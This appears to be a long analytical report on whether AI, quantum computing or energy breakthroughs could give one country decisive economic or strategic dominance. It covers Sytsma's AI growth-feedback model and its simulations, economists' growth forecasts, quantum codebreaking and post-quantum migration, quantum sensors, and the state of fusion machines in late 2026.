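Better technology leads to wider deployment, and learning from that extra use improves the technology further. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Suppose the deployment gap has settled at ρ/|λz| times the technology gap, where ρ is how strongly better technology widens the deployment gap and |λz| is the rate at which the deployment gap tends to close. Learning, whose strength is β, then widens the technology gap at a rate of βρ/|λz|, while copying closes it at a rate of |λx|. The technology gap grows if the first rate is higher than the second.

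When hardware is scarce, what the leader learns depends on how much hardware it can buy, and if investment responds quickly the lead grows if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

A leading economy can spend its extra income on hardware to run more AI, and the experience it gains improves the technology. Scarce resources slow the leader down, but they can also protect its lead if a poorer follower cannot afford to match the investment.

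Sytsma gives sample values for several possible futures. Testing both conditions on three of them shows how they can differ.

| Case | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | The gap closes quickly |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.010 < 0.015 | The gap persists but stays limited |
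| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | The gap becomes extreme |

In the "stable gap" case, all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the lead would speed its own growth, and its logarithm would double about every five years. But the leader soon runs short of hardware and cannot buy more fast enough to sustain this growth. Strictly, the gap then closes very slowly, with its logarithm halving about every 32 years. A fourfold lead would still be about twofold a generation later, which is long enough to count as lasting.

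Chips matter more in this model than the best test scores. A Chinese company can come close to the best American models without China having as many data centres or as much AI at work in its economy. In a newsletter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that the same logic could favour China even without the best models, because it has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale. Jeffrey Ding's history also suggests that deployment matters, but in his cases the gains came slowly enough for other countries to respond.

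### What the simulations found

Because nobody knows the true values of these terms, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each time drawing values at random from wide ranges and simulating 20 years.

Between 20 and 24 per cent of runs converged, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the rest, the gap tended to grow. Between 39 and 62 per cent of all runs reached a hundredfold gap in income per person, which he uses as a marker of extreme dominance. If two blocs start level, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades to open such a gap. In the runs that diverged without reaching that mark, the leader ended only about 30 per cent richer on average, so most of the model's "decisive" leads are either overwhelming or still modest after 20 years.

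Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-reinforcing technology. All but two of the other 82 depended on the hardware loop. The runs with self-reinforcing technology typically took about 10 years to reach the gap, and the others about 14.5.

These shares depend largely on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight were positive, which means technology was self-reinforcing. With his ranges for the other terms, a positive λx always makes the gap grow, so at least that share of runs was bound to diverge.

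About 2,500 runs should have had self-reinforcing technology, and 78 per cent of them reached a hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, about 5 per cent did. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing technology a 10 per cent chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent instead of 51. If they gave it a 25 per cent chance, the figure would be about 24 per cent.

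Sytsma's results suggest that extreme dominance usually requires an exceptional assumption, although he wrote in his newsletter that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". The assumption is that better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to overcome copying, and the evidence for this from AI companies is still weak.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also hard to defend. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, and assumed that automated research would make progress four times as fast. He then guessed that half of the gain would matter for the wider economy and that a quarter of the resulting lead would survive copying. The result is the speed at which a gap would widen if only the leader had automated its research. But the equation multiplies λx by the existing gap, so it matches that speed only when the leader's AI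 is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. For larger gaps, the lead grows much faster in the equation than in his calculation.

If the leader's technology starts out 10 per cent better and λx is 0.5, it would be more than a million times better after ten years, even without help from the other loops. Sytsma acknowledges that a follower might copy faster as the gap grew, which would keep the gap finite, though still very large. His simulations include neither this effect nor a ceiling on technology.

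### What a follower could do in the model

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader's income per person is five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its supply of chips and other infrastructure. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented within the 20 years.

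| Response | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Interfering with hardware or deployment can break the loop if technology does not reinforce itself, but once it does, the interference slows the leader by about a year at most and usually does not stop it. The second column of percentages comes from only about 80 runs, so its exact figures are imprecise, but the difference between the two columns is very large.

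In the model, acting early helped more than acting forcefully. When technology was self-reinforcing, strong denial from the start prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes, compared with 11.5 per cent when it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma warns that a follower that waits for certainty could lose its chance to respond. But a follower is also most likely to mistake an ordinary lead for a decisive one when the gap is small, and the model leaves out the harm of needlessly provoking a rival.

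The model simply assumes that the follower can respond. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's chip supply only if it controlled something the leader needed, such as minerals or a step in chip production. It would probably have more of this leverage early, before the leader could afford to replace its suppliers, which is another reason timing would matter.

Several other simplifications affect the results:

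- AI can replace human workers in every task. Sytsma shows that a self-reinforcing lead remains possible without this assumption, though it could be slower or smaller.
- There are only two blocs, with no explicit trade in goods and no third countries that could help the follower or join the leader. Davidson's example of the German factory suggests that trade could help followers considerably.
- The strength of each loop stays the same for 20 years, whereas copying or the value of extra data might change as the gap grows.
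- AI stays under its owners' control.

Some of these omissions could also hurt the follower, for example if skilled workers moved to the richer bloc. The model does show that copying alone does not guarantee that a lead will close, since the leader can keep pulling away if it learns and invests faster than the follower copies. Whether any real economy is in that situation depends on values nobody has measured, particularly β and ρ. Sytsma used the whole range from 0 to 1 for each because there was no evidence to narrow it.

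### What economists expect

Most economists do not expect growth fast enough for one economy to outgrow all others. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public in late 2025 and early 2026 about what AI would do to the American economy. The median forecast in each group was annual growth of 2.5 per cent. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2 per cent in the medium term.

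The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year in 2050. AI experts expected 5.3 per cent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how very capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive.

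Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a former IBM executive who writes about technology, notes that annual growth of 3.5 per cent instead of 2.5 would make the American economy about 25 per cent larger by 2050. That large gain would give the United States a useful edge over rivals, but nothing close to dominance. If the rest of the world kept growing at 2.5 per cent, the United States would need more than a century at 3.5 per cent to go from a quarter of world output to half. At the AI experts' 5.3 per cent it would need about 41 years, and other countries would have to go without the same technology throughout.

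Economists who take much faster growth seriously usually assume that AI and robots can do nearly all work, including making more robots. A 2026 paper by Davidson and three co-authors, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors would lead to runaway growth within six years. The median economist in the survey evidently expects bottlenecks to prevent this, even with very capable AI. For instance, AI might design a new drug in a day, but patients would still have to complete a trial.

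Growth could also become much faster without continuing to accelerate. In one model by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth in a fully automated economy settles at about 18 per cent a year. If a leader's growth rate jumped from 2 to 18 per cent and a follower's did the same seven months later, the leader's economy would gain only about 9 per cent relative to the follower's. If the follower were ten years late, the leader's economy would more than quadruple relative to the follower's.

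## What a quantum computing breakthrough would give its owner

The case that a quantum computer could give its owner a decisive lead rests mainly on espionage, because a large enough machine could break the codes that protect most of the world's communications. Some people also expect military gains from quantum sensors and economic gains from simulating molecules. Few expect a quantum computer to do most of the work in an economy, though some expect this of AI.

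### What a quantum computer does well

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a **qubit**, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of both. Together, 100 qubits can be in a combination of all 2^100 possible strings of 100 bits, but measuring them gives only one string, so the machine cannot try every answer and pick out the right one. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out, as waves do when a crest meets a trough. Researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

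The largest known gains come from simulating molecules and from finding hidden repeating patterns, which is how a quantum computer would break codes. The gain for plain searching is much smaller, because Grover's algorithm still needs about √N steps to search N possibilities, and each quantum step is slow. If each step took a million times as long as on an ordinary computer, the quantum computer would be faster only for searches of more than a trillion possibilities. Nobody has shown a practical gain for running databases or training large AI models.

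To communicate in secret, two computers first use public-key cryptography to agree on a key. They then use that key to scramble their messages, usually with a different kind of code called AES. The public-key step uses either RSA, which is secure because large numbers are hard to factor, or elliptic curves, which rely on a related problem. A quantum computer could solve both problems. It would still need about 2^128 steps to break the strongest version of AES directly, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). At a billion steps a second, that would take about 10^22 years. An attacker would therefore break the public-key step and recover the AES key from it. This would not work against armed forces that deliver their AES keys by hand.

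Public-key codes also let a recipient check who sent a message or file. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists software updates, electronic passports and remote access to cloud servers among the systems that depend on elliptic-curve codes. An attacker who could forge a software company's signature could send its customers a false update, so a code-breaking machine would be useful for sabotage as well as spying.

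### Shor's algorithm on the number 15

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. The first step in factoring 15 is to pick a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and find the remainder when each power of 7 is divided by 15.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
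|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 7 | 1 | 7 | 49 | 343 | 2,401 | 16,807 |
| Remainder | 1 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 7 |

The remainders repeat every four steps, so the period is 4. It follows that 7^4 − 1, which is 2,400, is a multiple of 15. Because the period is even, this number splits neatly:

7^4 − 1 = (7^2 − 1) × (7^2 + 1) = 48 × 50

The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5. These are the prime factors of 15. An ordinary computer can find the largest shared factor of two numbers very quickly, even when the numbers are enormous.

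The difficult part is finding the period. An RSA-2048 key contains a number about 617 digits long, and the period can be hundreds of digits long too, so no ordinary computer could list the remainders until they repeat. A quantum computer puts a group of qubits into a combination of all the exponents they can represent, which for eight qubits are the numbers from 0 to 255. It computes the remainders for all of them together, then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which cancels the results that don't fit the repetition.

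When factoring 15 with 7 as the starting number, the measurement gives 0, 64, 128 or 192, each with a probability of a quarter. Dividing by 256 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the denominator is the candidate for the period. Results of 64 and 192 give the correct period, 4. A result of 128 gives 2, which a quick check rules out, and 0 gives no information about the period, so the user has to repeat about half the runs. Some starting numbers also fail. With 14, for example, the period is 2 and the method returns only 15 itself.

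The same approach breaks elliptic-curve codes. Their keys are much shorter, typically 256 bits against 2,048 for RSA, so a smaller machine can break them.

### How large the machine would have to be

Real qubits make errors. Designers of code-breaking machines usually assume about one error in every thousand operations, but factoring an RSA-2048 key takes billions. The solution is to spread each piece of information over many **physical qubits**, the actual devices, and check them constantly for errors, so that the group acts as a single, far more reliable **logical qubit**.

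Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, estimates the hardware and time this would take. His design has about 1,400 logical qubits, each needing 430 physical qubits when idle and 1,352 when active. With the space needed for computing, the total is 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million. One run would take about 12 hours, and the calculation would need about nine runs, or about five days in all.

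Six years earlier, Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, had estimated that this would take 20 million qubits. Several more estimates appeared in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowers the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 to under 100,000 physical qubits by connecting each qubit to many others. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, consider qubits made from atoms held in place by lasers. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use superconducting circuits designed to make one of the two main kinds of error extremely rare.

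| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Standard superconducting |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as in 2019 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, many more connections |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Atoms |
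| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | About 3 days | Cat qubits |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Same as in 2019 |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | About 26,000 | Up to 10 days | Atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | About 30,000 | About an hour | Cat qubits |

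The drop from 20 million qubits to one million is the most solid reduction, because Gidney kept his 2019 hardware assumptions and improved only the methods. He saw no way to cut the number another tenfold without changing those assumptions. The lower RSA estimates of 2026 rest on different ones. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, point out that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and that its error-correcting codes have not yet been extensively simulated.

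The cat-qubit estimate assumes that a qubit can go about a hundred years without one kind of error. Pappalardo and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for the cat-qubit company Alice & Bob, say that even two months, enough for an easier test problem, is far beyond anything measured so far. They estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits if each could go only an hour without that kind of error. The smallest atomic machines, with about 10,000 qubits, would take roughly three years to break one elliptic-curve key.

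Google's researchers have also stopped publishing their best methods. Babbush and colleagues withheld the details of their elliptic-curve attack and released a mathematical proof that lets others check the attack's size without learning how it works. If other groups do the same, outsiders will be less able to judge from public estimates what the leading country can do.

### The best machines of late 2026

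No machine known to the public comes close to these requirements.

| Machine | Country | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios (Quantinuum) | United States | 98 physical qubits | About 5 errors per million rounds of checking, in stored information |
| Willow (Google) | United States | 105 physical qubits | About 772 errors per million rounds |
| IBM, with the University of Chicago | United States | 70 logical qubits | 468 of the costliest kind of operation |
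| Zuchongzhi 3.2 | China | 107 physical qubits | A set of basic operations on logical qubits |
| Gidney's RSA-2048 design | None | 897,864 physical qubits | Would need about 1 error per million billion rounds and 6.5 billion costly operations |

The figures for Helios and Willow come from Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. Errors on Helios, which uses electrically charged atoms, fell about twelvefold with each step up in logical qubit size. If that continued, nine more steps would reach the error rate Gidney needs, with about 470 physical qubits for each logical one. This is a large extrapolation from three sizes. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that errors were roughly ten times as common when two logical qubits interacted as when they only stored information.

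A quantum computer's power depends on its speed as well as its number of qubits. Helios uses charged atoms as qubits, and these work 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than superconducting circuits, according to Babbush and colleagues. A calculation that takes superconducting circuits five days would take charged atoms between 16 months and 14 years, unless the machine had many more qubits to work in parallel.

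Chinese teams are close behind on some measures. China Science Daily (2026) reports that in 2025 teams at Google and in Hefei each made a logical qubit that becomes more reliable as it gets larger. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes the Zuchongzhi experiment, which went on to calculate with logical qubits. Its two-qubit operation had an average fidelity of only 64 per cent, where 100 per cent would be perfect, and the team's simulations suggest that physical errors must fall by about half before larger logical qubits help. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar work at Zhejiang University.

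Some of the most dramatic records have little to do with code-breaking. Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop "Jiuzhang 4.0," setting new world record in quantum computing* (2026) reports that a machine using particles of light solved one problem more than 10^54 times as fast as the best supercomputer. Researchers chose that problem because it is hard for ordinary computers, and the machine cannot run Shor's algorithm. IBM (2026) likewise used its 70 logical qubits on a problem designed to test quantum computers.

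If one country built a code-breaking quantum computer first, the machine would not help much with building the next one. Quantum computing has no equivalent of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so there is less reason to expect a small lead to grow.

### Replacing the vulnerable codes

A country can protect itself without building a quantum computer. **Post-quantum cryptography** uses codes that run on ordinary computers but rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started choosing such codes in 2016 and published its first three standards in 2024, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*. One is for agreeing on keys and two are for digital signatures.

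The new codes could also have weaknesses. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several years of scrutiny, with about an hour of computation on an ordinary computer. Many organizations therefore use hybrid schemes, which combine an old code with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Google Chrome has done this by default since 2024.

| Government | First main deadline | Later goal |
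|---|---|---|
| United States | End of 2030 for keys and end of 2031 for signatures, in the most important federal systems | Full federal migration in 2035 |
| European Union | End of 2030 for high-risk uses | As many other systems as feasible by 2035 |
| Britain | 2031 for the highest priorities | All systems by 2035 |
| China | Began choosing its own standards in 2025 | Announced no national deadline at that time |

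The US dates come from an order Trump signed on 22 June 2026, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*, and from a later White House memorandum. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, said in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* that the 2031 deadline was "too late. Way too late."

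Mondaq's *The Next Frontier Of Quantum Innovation* (2026) notes that the order also excludes national security systems, which have a separate timetable, and sets no deadlines for private owners of power grids and other infrastructure unless they are government contractors. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that NIST issued guidance in October on which systems agencies should change first. Changing a web browser's encryption takes one software update, but satellites, industrial controllers and bank machines may stay in use for decades.

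### Why stored messages stay exposed

A spy agency can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has a powerful enough quantum computer. Trump's order gives this practice, called "harvest now, decrypt later", as a reason for acting now, according to Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026).

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of who should worry. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret, y the years needed to migrate to new codes, and z the years until someone has a code-breaking machine. Some information will be exposed if

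x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to quantum-resistant encryption takes 7 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12. Because 10 + 7 is more than 12, the computer could expose records that are still sensitive. Records sent in the first two years will no longer be sensitive by year 12, but those sent between years 2 and 7 will be. If the hospital finished migrating in two years, all records sent under the old encryption would have lost their sensitivity by the time the computer arrived.

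By the same reasoning, a code-breaker's advantage would shrink against, for example, a country that finishes migrating at the end of 2030 and whose secrets matter for ten years.

| Machine ready at the end of | New messages the owner can read | Stored messages still worth reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | All, until the end of 2030 | Those from 2019 onwards |
| 2032 | None | 2023 to 2030 |
| 2036 | None | 2027 to 2030 |
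| 2040 | None | None |

Some secrets, such as the name of a spy or the design of a warhead, may stay sensitive for half a century. Switching to quantum-resistant encryption cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied.

The evidence that states are storing such traffic is indirect. Recorded Future's *Quantum Risk Explained* cites research showing that China Telecom repeatedly rerouted American, Canadian and Scandinavian internet traffic through Chinese networks between 2016 and 2019. The rerouting would have let someone copy the traffic, but it doesn't prove that anyone kept it. Recorded Future also sells security services, so it benefits when people worry about such threats. Still, storage is cheap, and rules leaked in 2013 let America's National Security Agency keep some encrypted messages for as long as they might help its codebreakers.

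The owner would also have to choose what to read. Gidney's machine would break about 70 RSA keys a year, and the elliptic-curve design, at about 20 minutes a key, would break about 26,000. Breaking an old RSA key might expose years of one organization's traffic, but modern web connections, which billions of people make every day, usually create a fresh key each time, so each run would decrypt only one connection.

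An early machine could do the most damage if its owner kept it secret. The Strategist's *Decrypting tomorrow's threats* warns that a quantum breakthrough could come as suddenly as the nuclear one did. The Belfer Center at Harvard estimates that building the machine will take a decade or more, and that changing the world's codes will take about as long. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports ending the use of the old codes between 2030 and 2035 because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

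### What codebreaking gave the Allies

The Second World War is the best-known case of one side reading the other's secret messages on a large scale. Polish mathematicians first broke the German Enigma cipher machine in 1932 and gave their methods to Britain and France in 1939. By the end of the war, about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

In 1942 American codebreakers learned that Japan was about to attack the Pacific island of Midway, and roughly when. The US Navy had its aircraft carriers waiting and sank four Japanese carriers. Codebreaking was decisive at Midway because the Americans had ships and pilots to act on the warning. A year earlier the British had read much of the German plan for invading Crete, but lost the island anyway, partly because they had almost no aircraft there.

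The Allies could not use everything they knew. If every ambush succeeded, the Germans would realize that someone was reading their messages and change the code. Before attacking a supply convoy to North Africa, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to "discover" it, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft.

The codebreaking advantage could also end suddenly. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley Park lost most of that traffic for about ten months. Germany was meanwhile reading one of the main codes the Allies used for their convoys.

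Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British intelligence, thought that codebreaking had shortened the Second World War by at least two years. His estimate is speculative, and even without codebreaking the atomic bomb might have ended the war in 1945. Still, few other single advantages can have been worth as much. Codebreaking worked because Germany kept trusting Enigma, but today every major government knows that its public-key codes may fail and how to replace them.

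According to the Munk School's *Research Articles Archive*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay calls the quantum threat a "self-denying prophesy" because the more credible it becomes, the harder people work to counter it. Lindsay (2020) still accepts that a working quantum computer could in principle endanger the whole digital world.

Lindsay's other argument, in *Demystifying the Quantum Threat* (2020), is that after decryption, intelligence agencies must still analyse a vast number of messages and deliver timely judgements to leaders who want them. A quantum computer doesn't help with those steps and could make them harder by adding more messages. Stalin, for example, received many warnings of the German invasion of June 1941 and refused to believe them. Lindsay wrote before AI could translate and summarize millions of documents, so analysis is now less of an obstacle than he supposed,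 but getting leaders to listen is no easier than it was in 1941.

A secret code-breaking quantum computer built soon could give a country several years of excellent intelligence, which would be useful in most circumstances and might be very valuable in a crisis or a war. It would give the country primacy only if it arrived well before rivals migrated to quantum-resistant encryption, stayed secret, and if those rivals relied on public-key codes for their most important military messages.

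### Quantum sensors and submarines

Quantum sensors use atoms or superconducting circuits to measure magnetic fields, gravity or acceleration very precisely. They are a separate technology from quantum computers, so a country with the best computer would not automatically have the best sensors. Their most alarming possible use is finding the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which are the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy.

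Aircraft can already detect the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull at about a kilometre or less. The disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so an instrument 1,000 times as sensitive would reach only ten times as far. At ten kilometres, natural variations from waves, solar activity and seabed rocks would be much stronger than the hull's signal, and a better sensor would pick up those variations more precisely too. Navies could subtract some of them by comparing readings from many sensors, but they would need to have all those sensors in the right waters.

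Detecting submarines by their gravity is even less promising. A submerged submarine weighs almost exactly as much as the water it displaces, so its pull differs very little from that of the sea around it.

Quantum sensors may help submarines more than they help the ships and aircraft hunting them. Very accurate accelerometers would let a submarine navigate for longer without coming near the surface for a satellite signal. Britain tested quantum navigation equipment on an aircraft in 2024, though it was still far from ready for routine use.

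### Chemistry and materials

Simulating molecules may become practical before code-breaking does. Thomas Wong, a physicist at Creighton University, said that known useful applications need on the order of 100 logical qubits, according to The Vanguard USA. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would provide that many logical qubits, and it hopes to offer a fully error-corrected computer by 2029.

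A common test case is FeMoco, a cluster of atoms in an enzyme that lets bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperatures. Factories make ammonia for fertilizer at high temperature and pressure, which uses 1 to 2 per cent of the world's energy. Ordinary computers struggle to simulate FeMoco because its electrons all influence one another. Babbush and colleagues show that the number of quantum operations needed to simulate it has fallen steeply over the past decade.

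A simulation would only explain how the enzyme works. Chemists would still have to design a catalyst that imitates it, make the catalyst cheaply and keep it working for years, and companies would have to build the plants. AI is also improving at predicting the behaviour of molecules on ordinary computers, which reduces what a quantum computer would add. The leader could keep its machines from rivals, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced quantum computers since 2024, but rivals could still learn a lot about the chemistry from products and patents.

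The industrial process for ammonia was itself a breakthrough of this kind. Germany opened the first plant in 1913, and when war began a year later it could make explosives without the Chilean nitrates that the British blockade cut off. That probably kept Germany fighting for years longer. It still lost, and within about a decade of the armistice France, Britain and the United States were making ammonia in similar ways.

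## What an energy breakthrough would give its owner

Every industry uses energy, so a country with a much cheaper source of it would seem to gain more than one with a quantum computer that can break codes. But several different discoveries could count as an energy breakthrough, and some would be much harder to keep from rivals than others.

### The candidates

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Deuterium is plentiful, at 33 grams in every cubic metre of seawater, according to the *FAQs* of ITER, the international fusion project in southern France. But the world has a stock of at most about 20 kilograms of tritium, produced by heavy-water fission reactors, and a fusion plant producing one gigawatt of heat would use about 70 kilograms a year. Such a plant would have to make its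 own tritium from lithium, which nobody has yet done on that scale.

A breakthrough that made solar power or storage cheaper would improve products that factories already sell by the million. A battery that held several days of electricity at low cost would let solar panels and wind turbines replace most other power stations. The inventor would profit from selling the battery, but anyone who bought one would get the cheap electricity.

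Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but the practical ones work only when very cold. One that worked at room temperature would save most of the roughly 5 per cent of American electricity that the grid loses on the way to customers, and it could make powerful magnets cheaper to run. In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed to have made one, called LK-99. Laboratories in several countries made their own samples within weeks and found that the material did not superconduct. If the claim had been true, South Korea would have had only a short head start, because the recipe was already published.

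### Fusion gain and useful electricity

**Fusion gain**, written Q, is the fusion energy a machine produces divided by the energy used to heat its fuel. Physicists call a Q of 1 breakeven. According to ITER, the record for a machine that holds its fuel with magnets is 0.67, set by the JET machine in Britain in 1997. JET, a tokamak (a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets), produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating.

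The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California has done much better by firing 192 lasers at a small capsule of fuel. On 7 April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility. NIF is the only machine to have passed breakeven.

Gain doesn't count most of the electricity a machine uses. NIF's lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each two-megajoule shot, according to the physics organization AIP. The record shot therefore released about 3 per cent of the energy the lasers drew. A power station would lose more than half of that heat in turning it into electricity, so only about 1 per cent of the energy drawn would be recovered as electricity.

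A laser fusion plant would break even on electricity when its gain, multiplied by the efficiency of its lasers and the efficiency of its generators, equals 1. NIF's lasers are about 0.5 per cent efficient, but the physicist Michael Campbell told Physics World that modern ones can reach 20 per cent. If a plant had lasers that efficient and its generators turned 40 per cent of the heat into electricity, it would need a gain of 12.5, three times NIF's record, to power itself. At a gain of 50 it would still use a quarter of its output to run the lasers. It would also have to fire about ten times a second, while NIF fires a few hundred times a year.

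A tokamak's full energy balance includes the electricity used by its magnets, cooling and control systems. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026), an American company, expects its planned ARC power plant to turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 0.4 gigawatts of net electricity.

### The machines in late 2026

| Machine | Location | State | Gain | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIF | United States | Running at reduced energy during repairs | 4.13 achieved | None |
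| SPARC | United States | About 80% complete in July 2026 | More than 10 planned | None |
| ITER | France, with seven members | Six of nine core modules in place | 10 planned | None |
| BEST | China | Main assembly more than half complete | More than 1 planned | Demonstration planned for about 2030 |

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) mainly supports the American nuclear arsenal. In October 2025 its operators exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to fusion neutrons to check that warheads would survive a nearby nuclear explosion. The laboratory has cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it repairs worn optics. It plans to raise the limit to 2.6 megajoules, which could allow yields above 30 megajoules, still only a tenth of the electricity the lasers use now. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) reports that changing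 how tungsten is distributed in the capsule's shell raised the yield to as much as 2.2 times that of the closest similar shot. As of late November, the record yield was still 8.6 megajoules.

SPARC is CFS's tokamak, meant to prove the design of ARC. Its magnets use a newer superconductor and can reach 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 for ITER. Other things being equal, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so a stronger field allows a much smaller machine. Writing for the company in August, Shankland (2026) said in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating "in coming months". In October, Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión* gave 2027 as the target. Operators will begin with low-power tests, so breakeven would come later still. The company's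 physicists say they have several ways of reaching it, but the company is also raising money, which gives it good reason to sound confident.

**ITER** is much larger and slower. ITER (2026) announced in July that it had installed the sixth core module nearly six months early and expected to install the last by mid-2027. It plans to start research in 2034 and to use deuterium and tritium from 2039, four years later than previously planned, according to slides by Becoulet.

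BEST, in Hefei, should be complete by the end of 2027, according to Antena 3's *„Soarele artificial” al Chinei a trecut de jumătatea lucrărilor*, which relays Chinese state media. China might therefore reach breakeven in magnetic fusion only a year or two after the United States, or before it if SPARC has trouble. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* estimates Chinese public and state-directed investment in fusion at $6.5 billion to $13 billion. CFS alone has raised $4 billion.

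**Sharing of fusion research.** Both China and the United States belong to ITER, whose members share its results. Commonwealth Fusion Systems published papers on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant, in an open journal. The papers were written by 58 scientists, most of them from universities. In September it placed its largest order for superconducting tape with Fujikura, a Japanese company (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026).

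American fusion companies also try to keep some advances to themselves. Inertia Enterprises (2026) has licensed nearly 200 of Livermore's laser-fusion patents, some exclusively. A patent can keep competitors out of a market for about 20 years, but the owner has to publish the method, and a rival government could ignore the patent at home. Unpublished knowledge of how to make good fuel capsules or magnets might stay exclusive for longer.

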